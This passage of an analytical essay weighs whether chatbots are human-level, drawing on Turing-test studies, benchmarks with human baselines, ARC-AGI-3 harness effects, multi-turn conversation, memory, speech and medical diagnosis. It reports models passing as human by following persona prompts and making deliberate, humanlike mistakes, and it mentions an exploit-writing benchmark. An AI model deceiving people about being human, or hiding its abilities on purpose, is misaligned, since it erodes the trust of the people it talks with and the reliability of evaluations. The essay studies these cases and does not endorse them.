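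Robert French, a cognitive scientist, had the opposite worry, that intelligent machines would fail the test. In *Peeking behind the screen* (French, 2000), he argues that no computer could pass a rigorous test unless it had experienced the world as people have. A judge could expose it with what he calls subcognitive questions, which draw on associations that people pick up over a lifetime without noticing. For example, the judge could ask how well the name "Flugly" would suit a teddy bear, or a glamorous film star. People who have never seen the word tend to agree on the answers but can't easily say why.

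French concludes that the Turing test is too hard and too centred on humans to measure intelligence in general. He illustrates this with a story about an island where the only flying creatures are seagulls. The islanders' philosophers decide that something can fly if nobody can tell it from a seagull on radar. Anything that passes their test can certainly fly, but bats, helicopters and jet aircraft all fail it.

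French was probably wrong about the questions, much as Kapor was about tacit knowledge. Within about a year, simple statistics on some 350 million web pages were enough to give sensible answers to a sample of them, and today's models have learned from far more text. He could reply that five minutes with an untrained judge is not a rigorous test, and Jones and Bergen's judges did not set out to probe this kind of association. His main point has held up much better. Like the helicopter on the island's radar, GPT-4.5 without its persona failed because it didn't resemble the right thing, and a few sentences of instruction fixed that without making it any more capable.

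Bergen similarly told UC San Diego that the test is increasingly "measuring humanlikeness", since machines now answer many questions faster and more accurately than people. He and Jones add in the paper that judges can't observe humanlikeness directly. A judge has only an idea of what humans are like and another of what AI is like, and picks the witness who fits the first better or the second worse. This explains how GPT-4.5 could seem more human than a real person, since it had instructions to match an idea of a person and real people don't try to. Jones and Bergen suggest that the human witnesses might have done as well with the same instructions to play an introverted nineteen-year-old.

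They are less convincing when they argue that simple tricks can't explain a pass. They reason that the machine must seem more human than the person it is up against, so it isn't enough to avoid looking like a machine. But a trick can beat a real person if the judge believes in the wrong sign. The Finnish judges cited colloquial language as a reason for their choice in 23 rounds, always as evidence of a human. They were right twice, wrong fifteen times and undecided six times. When people imitate other people, by contrast, language is usually what gives them away.

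### The clues that judges missed

A judge may fail to tell a machine from a person for two reasons. The machine's words may be too much like a person's for any judge to tell the difference, or they may contain clues that this judge missed. In *Beyond pass or fail* (October 2026), Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues call the first a failure of encoding and the second a failure of readout. An ordinary Turing test can't distinguish the two failures, but each can be measured separately.

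Zhao and colleagues used a psychology test called Strange Stories, in which people read about a lie, a joke or a misunderstanding and explain what a character meant. They collected correct answers from people, GPT-4 and GPT-5. Each of 3,824 human judges then saw one answer from a person and one from a model and had to pick out either the human's or the machine's.

To find out what clues the answers contained, the researchers trained a simple statistical model on twelve features, such as length, typing errors and punctuation. The model separated people from GPT-4 with 98% accuracy and from GPT-5 with about 93%, so GPT-5 wrote somewhat more like a person but still left plenty of clues. The human judges used these clues much less effectively. When they had to find the human's answer, their sensitivity (where 0 means guessing) was 1.10 against GPT-4 and only 0.27 against GPT-5. GPT-5 scored 2.01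 as a judge on the same task.

The human judges went wrong partly because their clues were out of date. GPT-4's answers were longer than people's, so length was a good clue. GPT-5's answers were not longer, but they had denser punctuation and fewer typing errors than people's. Many judges still relied on length. Judges who frequently used chatbots were better at identifying GPT-5's answers, which suggests that people can learn to do so, though Jones and Bergen found no such advantage in live conversation.

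The paper also compares what judges did with what they said they did, which Zhao and colleagues call meta-readout. GPT-5 was excellent at telling chatbots from humans, but people described their own methods more accurately. For instance, GPT-5 said it treated detailed and readable answers as signs of a machine, when its choices showed that it treated them as signs of a human.

These were single written answers, and nobody had told the models to pose as people, so the study can't by itself explain what happened in San Diego. *Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026), which Jones co-wrote, provides more direct evidence. It tested automatic judges on transcripts of 557 of the longer pairs of conversations from Jones and Bergen's experiment. The original human judges had been right about 55% of these pairs. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was right about 76%, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 about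 78%, and GPTZero, a commercial detector that relies on how well a language model can predict the wording, about 89%.

So the clues were there in live conversation as well. The persona prompt hid them from AI judges in much the same way as it hid them from people. Opus 4.6 caught 96% of the machines without a persona and only 59% of those with one, while the human judges went from 69% to 40%. GPTZero hardly noticed the difference. It had its own blind spot, though, and caught ELIZA only 59% of the time, because ELIZA's canned sentences don't look like a language model's output. The two AI judges caught ELIZA every time. (They are also newer than the models they were judging and may have seen text from them in training, which would make the task easier.)

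Judges took GPT-4.5 for the human in 73% of its games. If nothing had distinguished it from the humans, that figure would have been about 50%. The judges were picking up on a real difference but mistaking it for a sign of being human, so a person who reversed their verdicts would have identified GPT-4.5 correctly 73% of the time.

"Indistinguishable from a human" is too strong a description of any of these models, because a detector can tell them from people even though untrained judges can't in a short text chat. The models still meet the first of the four bars, passing for human, because that bar is about what people can tell. They may not keep meeting it, since people could learn better clues, as some of the heavy chatbot users apparently had. Developers could then train their models to hide those clues too. Jones and Bergen suggest using expert judges, paying judges for correct answers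 and letting them practise with feedback. Until someone runs such tests, nobody will know how much of the models' success depends on the judges' inexperience.

### Failing by being too good

Failing the test also proves less than it seems to. Turing saw one reason in 1950. He thought a machine playing the game would have to make mistakes on purpose, because perfect arithmetic would give it away at once. In his sample dialogue, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764, and the witness waits about thirty seconds and answers 105,621 instead of 105,721.

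Modern chatbots have this problem with nearly every subject, not just arithmetic. Bergen told UC San Diego that the models won by making the kinds of mistakes people make, not by showing what they knew. The prompt that ChatGPT 5.2 wrote for itself allowed it to be unsure and stated that its aim was not to seem intelligent or helpful. To pass, a model has to hide many of the abilities that would help it meet the other three bars.

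Training can also make a model fail. Developers generally train their chatbots to say they are AI when asked, and as Jones and Bergen point out, a language model with no prompt would fail for that trivial reason. When choosing a chatbot, Temtsin and colleagues ruled out any that answered yes to "Are you a bot?" Di Maio and colleagues suspect that training for safety and honesty also affects a model's style in subtler ways, which would help explain why people could identify the models in their study regardless of size, but they did not test the idea. When a chatbot fails Turing's game because its developers trained it to admit that it is AI, the failure doesn't show how well it can hold a conversation.

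## How chatbots score against people on tests of knowledge, reasoning and work

Turing thought a machine would have to hide its skill at arithmetic to win his imitation game. Benchmarks don't penalize a chatbot for revealing that it's a machine, so it can do its best. But a score of 80% doesn't show how the chatbot compares with people. To judge whether it is human-level, researchers also have to give people the same tasks and reduce their results to one number. The verdict can depend on which people they choose, how they test them, and how they combine the results.

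### Which people?

ARC Prize, the foundation behind the ARC-AGI puzzles, has used a different human comparison for each version of its test. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people who tried the private puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 scored 97% and 98% and between them solved every puzzle. For ARC-AGI-2, between two and ten untrained members of the public attempted each puzzle, and every puzzle in the final set was solved by at least two of them. The human score of 100% on ARC-AGI-2 is therefore a group result, and one person would usually score less.

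ARC-AGI-3 replaced the puzzles with small games that have no stated rules or goal. The player sees a grid of coloured squares and has to work out by trial and error what each move does and how to win. About 500 members of the public played the games. For each level, ARC Prize took the median number of moves among the players who finished it, and a system scores 100% by finishing every level in no more moves than that. This baseline is demanding because it leaves out everyone who gave up, and hardly anyone can match the median on every level of every game. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. By that estimate, a model that scored 60% on those games would beat the average tester, even though a chart would show it well below the "human" score of 100%.

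The gap between one person and a group of people widens when a test covers several subjects. In a made-up example, a chatbot scores 70% in each of law, medicine and plumbing. An average adult scores 30% in each, and a specialist scores 90% in their own subject and 30% in the other two. The chatbot beats the average adult in every subject but loses to the specialist in that subject. It also beats every specialist on the average across all three, by 70% to 50%. A headline could accurately report any of these three results.

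The claim being tested should determine which people chatbots are compared with. An average adult is the right comparison for the claim that chatbots match a typical adult, but not for a claim about work. Todd points out in *Do we already have AGI?* that employers fill most jobs with specialists rather than people chosen at random. The hardest standard is to match the best person at every task, which no individual can do. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* mocks the demand that one system should do PhD-level mathematics, write prizewinning fiction and make a fortune on the stock market, as if this were what it takes to be human.

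### A score out of 100

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, October 2025) is the most detailed attempt to set a standard for comparing AI with people. It defines AGI as an AI that at least matches a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill in each. Its 33 authors include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and the sceptic Gary Marcus. The list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed over about a century by studying which test results tend to rise and fall together. The list has ten areas, each worth 10% of the total score.

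| Area | Example of what it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Understanding a long document, finding typing errors | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Working out an unstated rule | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Reordering a list, following a film | 2% | 4% |
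| Long-term memory storage | Recalling what someone said yesterday | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Producing ideas quickly, not making up facts | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Spotting what is wrong in a picture | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Recognising speech, keeping a rhythm | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Reading, copying and reacting quickly | 3% | 3% |
| Total | | 27% | 57% |

GPT-5 scores 29 out of 30 for knowledge, literacy and mathematics, which make up most of what school exams test, and 28 out of 70 across the other seven areas. Each area is worth at most ten points, so exceptional ability in one does not make up for weakness in another. Once a system has the mathematics of a well-educated adult, it gains no more points for proving a famous theorem. A system that was superhuman in nine areas but had no ability in the tenth would score 90%.

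GPT-5 got none of the ten points for long-term memory storage, which the next section covers. Henry Molaison, the patient who could not form lasting memories of events, would also have lost most of those points. In memory retrieval, GPT-5 got four of the six points for fluency and none of the four for avoiding hallucinations. One sample question for hallucinations asks which strategy won Napoleon his South African campaign, although he never fought there.

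Weighting all ten scores equally is a choice to value breadth, and it makes speed count as much as reasoning. Dropping sight and hearing, as someone interested only in text chatbots might, changes little, since GPT-5 would then have 47 points out of 80, or 59%. But a geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, would give GPT-5 zero because one of its scores is zero. So 57% doesn't mean that GPT-5 was 57% of the way to AGI, and the missing points may not be equally hard to get.

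It is also somewhat unclear whose ability a score of 100% describes. Hendrycks and colleagues say they mean abilities that well-educated individuals frequently have, not the combined skills of all such people. But their sample questions cover the shape of a sulphur tetrafluoride molecule, the role of Iran's Guardian Council and the value of an integral containing an exponential. Many people with degrees would miss at least two of those. The table of scores doesn't include any for people, and a real well-educated adult would probably score somewhat below 100%.

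As of August 2026, the website of Hendrycks and colleagues listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, so no 2026 model has an official score. GPT-5 scored 57%. It lost three points in on-the-spot reasoning, one for adapting to feedback and two for working out rules, which are roughly the skills that ARC-AGI-3 tests. GPT-6 Astra's result on that test led Greg Brockman and others to talk of an AGI era. If Astra recovered all three points, the total would rise to 60%. Astra would surely gain in other areas too, but nobody has published the figures.

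### GPT-6 Astra in September 2026

The AGI Society collected Astra's scores a week after its release. The table adds GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous top model, from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

| Test | What the model has to do | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3, standard set-up | Learn unfamiliar games, with only its own notes to go on | 7.8% | 62.7% |
| ARC-AGI-3, reasoning kept | The same, with its earlier reasoning available | No score on the same games | 99.9% |
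| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Solve research-level mathematics problems with checkable answers | 83.0% | 97.6% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Carry out tasks in ordinary computer software, with partial credit | 65.7% | 72.6% |
| AutomationBench | Complete long chains of automated actions | 18.1% | 41.4% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Answer hard questions from specialists in many academic fields | No score given | 57.2% |

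Only ARC-AGI-3 comes with a human comparison here, so the other percentages are easy to misread. Humanity's Last Exam covers so many fields that almost certainly nobody alive could get 57%, which makes the score better than it looks. By contrast, a careful office worker might well beat 41.4% on AutomationBench, which MindStudio, a company that sells tools for building AI agents, describes as a test of longer chains of actions rather than single clicks. In 2024, computer science students completed about 72% of the tasks in the original OSWorld. Astra's score on version 2.0 is almost exactly the same, but the tasks have changed since then, so the two scores aren't comparable.

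The two ARC-AGI-3 scores differ because of the harness, the software that passes moves and screens between the game and the model. The standard harness discards the model's private reasoning after every move, though it lets the model keep short notes. When OpenAI examined it in July, it also dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. The other harness keeps the reasoning and summarises older stretches when space runs out. Astra scored higher in that harness with its reasoning effort set to "none" (96.7%) than in the standard one at maximum effort. Many reports compare Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says TNW's own coverage did this too, and corrects the comparison to 62.7% against 7.8%, which is still a very large increase.

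*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that ARC Prize keeps both scores because the standard harness treats every company's model alike, and because it believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. But the higher score seems fairer for a comparison with people, since the human players kept their memories between moves. It is also closer to the performance ChatGPT users get.

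But a good harness can raise a model's score a lot. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues describe software that makes a model write out each game as a program, check the program against what happens, and plan with it. In July 2026, weeks before Astra, they reported 99% with two Claude models and 95% with GPT-5.6 Sol, which had scored 13% on the same games in the standard harness. These scores are somewhat inflated, because they used the public games and, when a game went badly, reran it with a stronger model or setting and kept the better result. Still, the models themselves had not changed. People had supplied the idea of treating a game as a program to discover, and Astra later did something similar without being given the method.

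### The models of November

Astra did eight times as well as its predecessor, Sol, on one measure, but other tests in the same week showed a much smaller improvement. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports a score of 61 for both models on the Intelligence Index, which combines many benchmarks.

By December 2026 it was no longer the strongest public model. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first and GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released on 17 November, second. GPT-6.2 Astra scored five points higher on the index than GPT-6 Astra and improved most clearly in science, but its coding score did not change. Its hallucination rate was 59%, which means that when it didn't know the answer to a factual question, it guessed 59% of the time. This suggests that the retrieval points GPT-5 lost in 2025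 would still be hard to win.

The newer model's gains look largest on tests of work. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026), it scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra's 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multistep professional work. It also beat Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points, though Fable's result leaves out nine tasks. Harvey, a company that makes AI for lawyers, found that the newer model completed more than three times as many of Harvey's legal tasks as GPT-6 Astra. The two models were released eleven weeks apart, so low scores on tests of work soon become outdated.

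### Theorems and half-day tasks

GPT-5.6 Sol is the clearest example of how uneven these systems are. It solved the cycle double cover conjecture, which mathematicians had been trying to prove since the 1970s. The conjecture states that any network in which no single link connects two parts that would otherwise be separate has a set of loops that together run along every link exactly twice. The same model scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3's games, which members of the public could play with no preparation.

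Astra's own mathematics includes two results on prime numbers. For more than a decade, the best result had been that infinitely many pairs of primes lie at most 246 apart. Julia Stadlmann recently lowered this number to 240, and Astra then helped to lower it to 186. Astra also improved part of a bound on unusually large gaps between primes that had stood for over 80 years. Anthropic's models followed in November with a result on the Riemann hypothesis. On problems like these, the machines have outdone every mathematician who has tried.

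Lists of such successes can mislead, however, because one AI system can't necessarily do everything that several can do between them, as the AGI Society points out using the Navier–Stokes proof as its example. Comparing a person with the combined results of OpenAI and Anthropic is as unfair as comparing a chatbot with the combined skills of humanity. The example of Sol and the cycle double cover conjecture avoids this problem because the success and the failure are both from the same model.

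Ordinary work gives a more modest picture. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), from 18 November, covers tasks that the company's own researchers hand to coding agents. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the estimates:

| Time a person would need | Completed without human help, March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
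| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

The kind of task mattered at least as much as its length. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded unaided in 79% of cases that involved watching a training run for problems, but in only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models.

These figures are estimates from daily use, not results from a fixed test. OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed what they delegate. The rise from 23% to 46% understates the progress if they hand over harder tasks as the agents improve, and overstates it if they have learned which tasks suit an agent. The other 54% were not necessarily failures. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* notes an earlier OpenAI finding, from September, that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention. Human colleagues ask questions too, and nobody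 has measured how many of these tasks a new researcher would finish without help.

Even so, the figures count against the claim that chatbots can do a remote worker's job, at least this one. An employee who needed help with, or failed at, two half-day tasks out of three would take up a lot of someone else's time. The results also seem hard to reconcile with those of the evaluator METR. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put the time horizon of the best public models at up to 27 hours, meaning that they complete tasks of that length half the time. Those tasks had checkable answers, while much of the work a researcher delegates is probably harder to check.

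OpenAI's GDPval test compares models directly with specialists. Professionals judge work from their own occupation without knowing whether a colleague or a model produced it. A GDPval result would be the natural evidence for a claim about paid work, but EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) notes that OpenAI reported none for Astra.

### Three readings of an uneven profile

People who think human-level chatbots already exist can reply that humans are uneven too, since most lawyers would score nothing on FrontierMath. They can argue that a few low scores matter no more for a chatbot than for a person, provided the other scores are high enough and cover a broad enough range. Forrester takes a cautious version of this view, calling the AGI that has arrived "just barely competent". Todd notes that even the 2025 update of the Google DeepMind paper that introduced the levels rates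 current systems lower, at "Emerging", one level below "Competent".

On the view that human-level chatbots are a few years away, the low scores show what work remains, and they are rising fast. AutomationBench scores more than doubled from one OpenAI model to the next, and the share of two-to-four-hour tasks completed unaided doubled in seven months. Bauschard calls Astra "proto-AGI" because it is a major advance in learning and in using computers but has not yet shown robust ability across real life. However, the remaining points may be the hardest to gain. GPT-5 scored zero for memory storage, as GPT-4 had two years earlier, even though GPT-5's overall score was thirty points higher.

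Sceptics can treat this unevenness as evidence for their view. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig had warned that passing an exam is weaker evidence of related abilities in a model than in a person. If a model can prove a fifty-year-old conjecture but can't get through a simple game, a high score may be evidence only of the skill it measures. That is a serious problem for the argument in *Nature*, which infers general intelligence from a collection of strong results. It is less serious for a test like the one Hendrycks and colleagues devised, which checks each ability separately instead of inferring one from another. The most striking example of unevenness was also partly due to the harness.

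### Ability or familiarity?

Even when developers don't deliberately train a model on a benchmark, its training text may contain the questions, because that text includes much of the public internet. ARC Prize therefore reports top scores only on puzzles it has not published. This doesn't fully solve the problem. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3 in late 2025, it gave the model grids of numbers with no mention of colours, yet the model's reasoning referred to the numbers by the colours ARC uses on its website. The model had evidently learned about the format in training, although those particular puzzles were unpublished.

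The best evidence from 2026 comes from OpenAI's own figures. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Astra scored 100% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5%. Because information about old flaws might have been in the training data, OpenAI built a second version from flaws of the previous three months. On that version, Astra scored 39% and Sol scored 5.5%. Some of the drop could be due to the new flaws being harder to exploit, but Astra's perfect score on the old ones clearly overstated its ability. Progress also looks greater on the new version, where Astra's score was seven times Sol's, compared with 1.3 times on the old one.

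A model can also be familiar with a type of question. In late 2025, OpenAI tested GPT-5.2 on new physics, chemistry and biology questions written by experts. The model got 77% of the Olympiad-style questions and 25% of the research tasks right. The questions had not leaked, but training material contains many exam problems with a clear statement and one right answer, and far fewer examples of open-ended research from start to finish.

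Some results can't come from memorised answers. There was no earlier proof of the cycle double cover conjecture, and no web page gave 186 as a bound on prime gaps. GPT-5.6 Sol also beat a randomised challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, a card game released after the model's training data ended, though it could have read a great deal about the first game. These results show real ability, but the ability is narrower than the phrase "superhuman at mathematics" suggests.

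Low scores can mislead too. In July, OpenAI changed the two harness settings, and Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, ten points below OpenAI's estimate for the average human tester. The company said it had seen the same problem on another public benchmark, where a generic harness had been discarding the model's reasoning. Astra's 41.4% on AutomationBench might be too low for a similar reason, or it might accurately measure a chatbot that loses track during long tasks.

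## How chatbots hold up in long, spoken and practical conversations

Benchmarks usually state a whole task in one message, but people seldom do. Someone who wants help with a budget might explain its purpose roughly, then remember a condition, then correct a number. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) measured how much worse chatbots perform when people talk to them this way. The paper later won a best paper award at ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, according to Microsoft's *Lost in Conversation*.

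The researchers took 600 tasks from existing benchmarks and split each into pieces. The tasks covered writing code, querying databases, issuing commands to software, school mathematics, describing tables and summarising documents. In one problem, a boy makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the chatbot must work out how long he needs to collect 60. In the split version, the user first asks only how long until the boy is ready, and mentions the rate, the target and the melting in separate messages. A second language model played the user and revealed at most one piece at a time. The conversation ended when the chatbot gave the right answer or the pieces ran out.

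Across 15 models and more than 200,000 simulated conversations, scores fell by 39% on average when models received a task in pieces over several messages. GPT-4.1, one of the best models tested, fell from 91.7% to 70.7% in mathematics and from 96.6% to 72.6% in code. Models kept about 95% of their original performance when they got all the reworded pieces as a list in one message, so the rewording does not explain the drop. Scores fell even when the pieces were split across only two messages.

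The models tended to answer too soon. A model that has been told how fast the boy makes snowballs and how many he wants, but not that some melt, can conclude that he needs three hours. The right answer is five, because eight of the 20 snowballs he makes each hour melt. Laban and colleagues found that models filled in missing details with guesses and then relied too heavily on their own earlier answers. Their performance also became less consistent. It fell by only 16% in each model's best runs, but the gap between a model's best and worst runs on the same task more than doubled.

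So the models could often do the tasks, but not reliably. It is hard to say how far below people this puts them, because nobody tested people on the same conversations, and people also make mistakes when instructions arrive piece by piece. Still, most adults who had answered "three hours" and then heard about the melting would just redo the sum. This failure counts against the claim that the chatbots of 2025 matched a typical adult in conversation.

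### Whether newer models still get lost

Laban's team reran the test on models from GPT-5 onward. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reported in February 2026 that the drop in accuracy had shrunk from 39% to 33%. Models improved most in Python programming, where some lost only 10 to 20%.

In September, *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reported results for eight models, including some small ones, on 414 of the same tasks. Average accuracy was 91.7% with the task in one message and 55.4% with it spread over several, a relative fall of about 40%. This test counted only the last reply, whereas Laban's team had accepted a right answer at any point in the conversation. Because the scoring was harsher, a fall this large does not necessarily mean that models had made no progress. Neither of the models below was its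 company's strongest.

| Task | GPT-5.6 Luna, one message | GPT-5.6 Luna, several | Claude Sonnet 5, one message | Claude Sonnet 5, several |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 96% | 93% | 97% | 88% |
| Mathematics | 95% | 77% | 95% | 65% |
| Database queries | 94% | 43% | 94% | 42% |
| Software commands | 87% | 41% | 95% | 51% |

The bottom row is suspicious because the best of the eight models at giving software commands over several messages was Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, with 56%. It is unlikely to follow a conversation better than Claude Sonnet 5. One possible explanation is that a stronger model that has already issued two of three commands doesn't repeat them in its last reply. A modest amount of extra training also raised the score of one of Google's small Gemma models from 40% to 83%, which looks more like correcting a habit than adding a missing ability.

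The mathematics errors are harder to excuse, because a human assistant who kept acting on ideas the boss had dropped would soon be reprimanded. In one conversation, Jairus earns $0.80 per task and Jenny earns $0.50, and each does 20 tasks. The user suggested changing Jairus's pay to $0.90 and then rejected the idea, but GPT-5.6 Luna still used $0.90 and calculated the difference as $8 instead of $6. Across all the tasks the models were given, a rejected proposal lowered their scores by another eight percentage points.

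Other tests found smaller losses. Handa and Azad (2026) tested ten models on questions that require several facts, letting them search a collection of documents, in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* Answer quality fell by 11.7% on average, but Google's Gemma 4 31B lost almost nothing. Averaged over seven search methods, the whole loss came from rewording the questions as conversational clues, which made the searches less accurate. Spreading the clues over several messages did no further harm on average, because each message gave the system another chance to search.

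*ToolTurns* (November 2026) examines ordinary follow-up requests. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 74.7% on opening requests and 68.6% on second follow-ups. Part of this 6.1-point drop may come from the automatic judge, which did not have access to all the evidence the model had gathered earlier.

The gap has therefore narrowed for code and for some models, but it has not closed, though it does not look permanent. *Found in Conversation* (Chen, Wu and Leskovec, 2026) reports training small models to answer a task split across several messages as they would answer the complete task. The models then kept 92 to 100% of their one-message performance. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) argues that models have the ability to do such tasks but fail because communication with the user breaks down. That may be right about the cause, but it is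 a weak defence of a chatbot, since keeping up with what the other person means is a large part of conversation. The results count against the already-here view as a description of present products. They give much less support to the not-soon view, because fairly modest training recovers much of the lost performance.

Length matters less for passing as human, at least to readers. *The Collective Turing Test* (Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues, 2025) showed people a real Reddit discussion beside one written by a model, and 39% of the time they mistook the model's for the real one. The model's discussions were not significantly easier to spot when they were longer. However, participants only read the threads and couldn't ask questions.

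### Notes about the user

To pick up a conversation a week later, a chatbot relies on notes saved from earlier chats. Software saves useful facts, such as the user's job or a preference for short answers. When the user writes again, it searches for relevant notes and adds them to the text that the model receives. *Beyond Memory Construction* (2026) uses GPT-4.1-mini to build the memory and GPT-5-mini to write the replies. *Agent Zero Memory* (2026) describes a more elaborate system that can simultaneously search a timeline of events, a map of how people and things are connected to those events, and a store of documents.

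This can fail at any step. The software may never save the fact, may not find it again, or may find an old version. The model may also be given the right note and not use it.

At first, researchers mainly tested recall. LongMemEval has 500 questions about past chats. Some involve dates or facts that have since changed, and others concern things the user never mentioned, which the chatbot should decline to answer. LoCoMo has 1,540 questions about conversations of hundreds of messages over many sessions. Newer tests are more demanding. *We Are What We Remember* (2026) traces the shift from retrieving a fact to using it unprompted, for instance by respecting a goal the user mentioned long ago or taking the initiative as someone with a shared history would.

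Good models still make mistakes when using facts from earlier in a conversation. In *Hy-MultiTurn* (July 2026), Grok 4.5 remembered that the user had a cat and knew that lilies are toxic to cats, but recommended other flowers that are also toxic to them. Plenty of people would make that mistake, since not everyone knows which flowers are toxic to cats. Gemini 3.1 Pro made a less forgivable one, reporting an old price after a user had revised it several times. *MIRAGE* (2026), which tests whether models still use earlier evidence deep into a conversation, found large differences, with retention scores of 94.0% for GPT-5 and 73.9% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

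Even a perfect system of notes would differ from learning, because notes change what the model reads without changing the model itself. Companies could also keep training a model on each user's conversations, but that would require a separate version for every user, and new training tends to damage old abilities, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. One advantage of notes over human memory is that a company can give all of them to a better model overnight.

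Hendrycks and colleagues, who gave GPT-5 no points for storing long-term memories, regard looking things up in outside records as a workaround that hides a missing ability. That seems too strict for conversation, where a friend who rereads a diary before each visit would still seem to remember your birthday. The model is at fault when it ignores a fact already in its context, but lost or outdated notes are mostly a product design problem. Chatbots' inability to improve with practice, which Dwarkesh Patel stresses, is also a real gap, but it matters mainly for doing a remote worker's job. Tests are beginning to cover it. *MemOps* (2026) notes that an existing benchmark, MemoryAgentBench, measures learning during use as one of four abilities.

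### Speech

Chatbots are much easier to recognise by voice than by text. For *Human or Machine?* (February 2026), 28 people recorded conversations of 20 to 60 seconds with nine speech systems in a studio. Nearly 400 people then listened to some of these recordings, along with conversations between humans, and judged whether the second speaker was a person.

| Second speaker | Taken for human, English | Taken for human, Chinese |
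|---|---|---|
| Real person | 86.7% | 70.0% |
| Best synthetic voice reading a script | 37.8% | 36.6% |
| Best system that held a conversation | 30.8% | 23.0% |

The 37.8% came from a synthetic voice reading both sides of a prepared dialogue, not from a chatbot. Although some of the scripts closely followed real human conversations, the voice passed less than half as often as a real person did. Among systems that generated their own replies, Kimi K1.5 did best in English and GPT-4o did best in Chinese. Their exact ranking means little, because the listeners heard only about nine recordings of each system in each language.

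Annotators scored the recordings on 18 qualities to find out how listeners could tell the machines from people. The systems came close to people in logic, pronunciation and remembering what had just been said. They did badly on rhythm and stress, rarely said "um", made no breathing noises and sounded emotionally flat. They were also too agreeable. A system might respond to a plan to spend five days in Korea with "That's absolutely amazing—fantastic choice!" Listeners who knew AI well were right 78.8% of the time, compared with 64.2% for those who knew it least.

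The test favored the systems in some ways. The researchers evened out the pauses between speakers, whereas in a live call the timing alone might have exposed some systems. They also threw out many human conversations with interruptions, because most of the systems couldn't interrupt or be interrupted naturally, and removed recordings in which a system admitted to being AI. But the systems had at most a short prompt asking them to sound human, not a detailed persona like the one that doubled GPT-4.5's win rate in text.

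These results are strong evidence that the speech systems of 2025 did not pass for human, but no evidence that they were less able than people, since a brilliant conversationalist can have a strange voice. Some of the clues, such as the lack of audible breathing, are design choices, because companies want a clear, polite assistant. Awkward timing and misplaced emphasis were probably real limits, at least when the recordings were made. In September 2026 Google released the speech model Gemini 3.8 Live, which Willison compares to OpenAI's GPT-Live family. Nobody seems to have published a similar listening test of either.

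### Diagnosis by questioning

A chatbot can do well in a practical conversation, such as a medical consultation, without seeming human. On 22 October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* in which its system MAI-DxO and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases. Both started with little information and had to ask questions and order tests before making a diagnosis. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, MAI-DxO was right 83% of the time and physicians with reference materials 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

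Microsoft had described the method in June 2025. A program called the gatekeeper holds the case file and reveals findings only on request. If the file lacks a test result, the gatekeeper generates one that fits the case. MAI-DxO has a language model play a panel of doctors. One keeps a list of likely diseases, another looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis, and a third watches the cost. In the June version, the physicians averaged only 20%, but they had no reference materials. Part of the machine's lead therefore depended on the conditions the researchers set for the physicians, though the lead was still a very large 47 points when they had reference materials.

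This is good evidence that human-level chatbots already exist. MAI-DxO has to decide what to ask next, which the models in Laban's experiment did poorly, and it does this better than trained professionals. However, it is a language model inside software built for one purpose, so the result doesn't necessarily apply to an ordinary chatbot.

The simulation also leaves out the patient. The gatekeeper answers accurately and in medical terms, while real patients can be frightened, forget what they took last Tuesday, or mention their chest pain only as they are leaving. Nobody has to examine a stomach or notice that someone looks ill. The hardest cases include no healthy people who need reassurance more than a scan, and a real generalist would refer many of these cases to a specialist.

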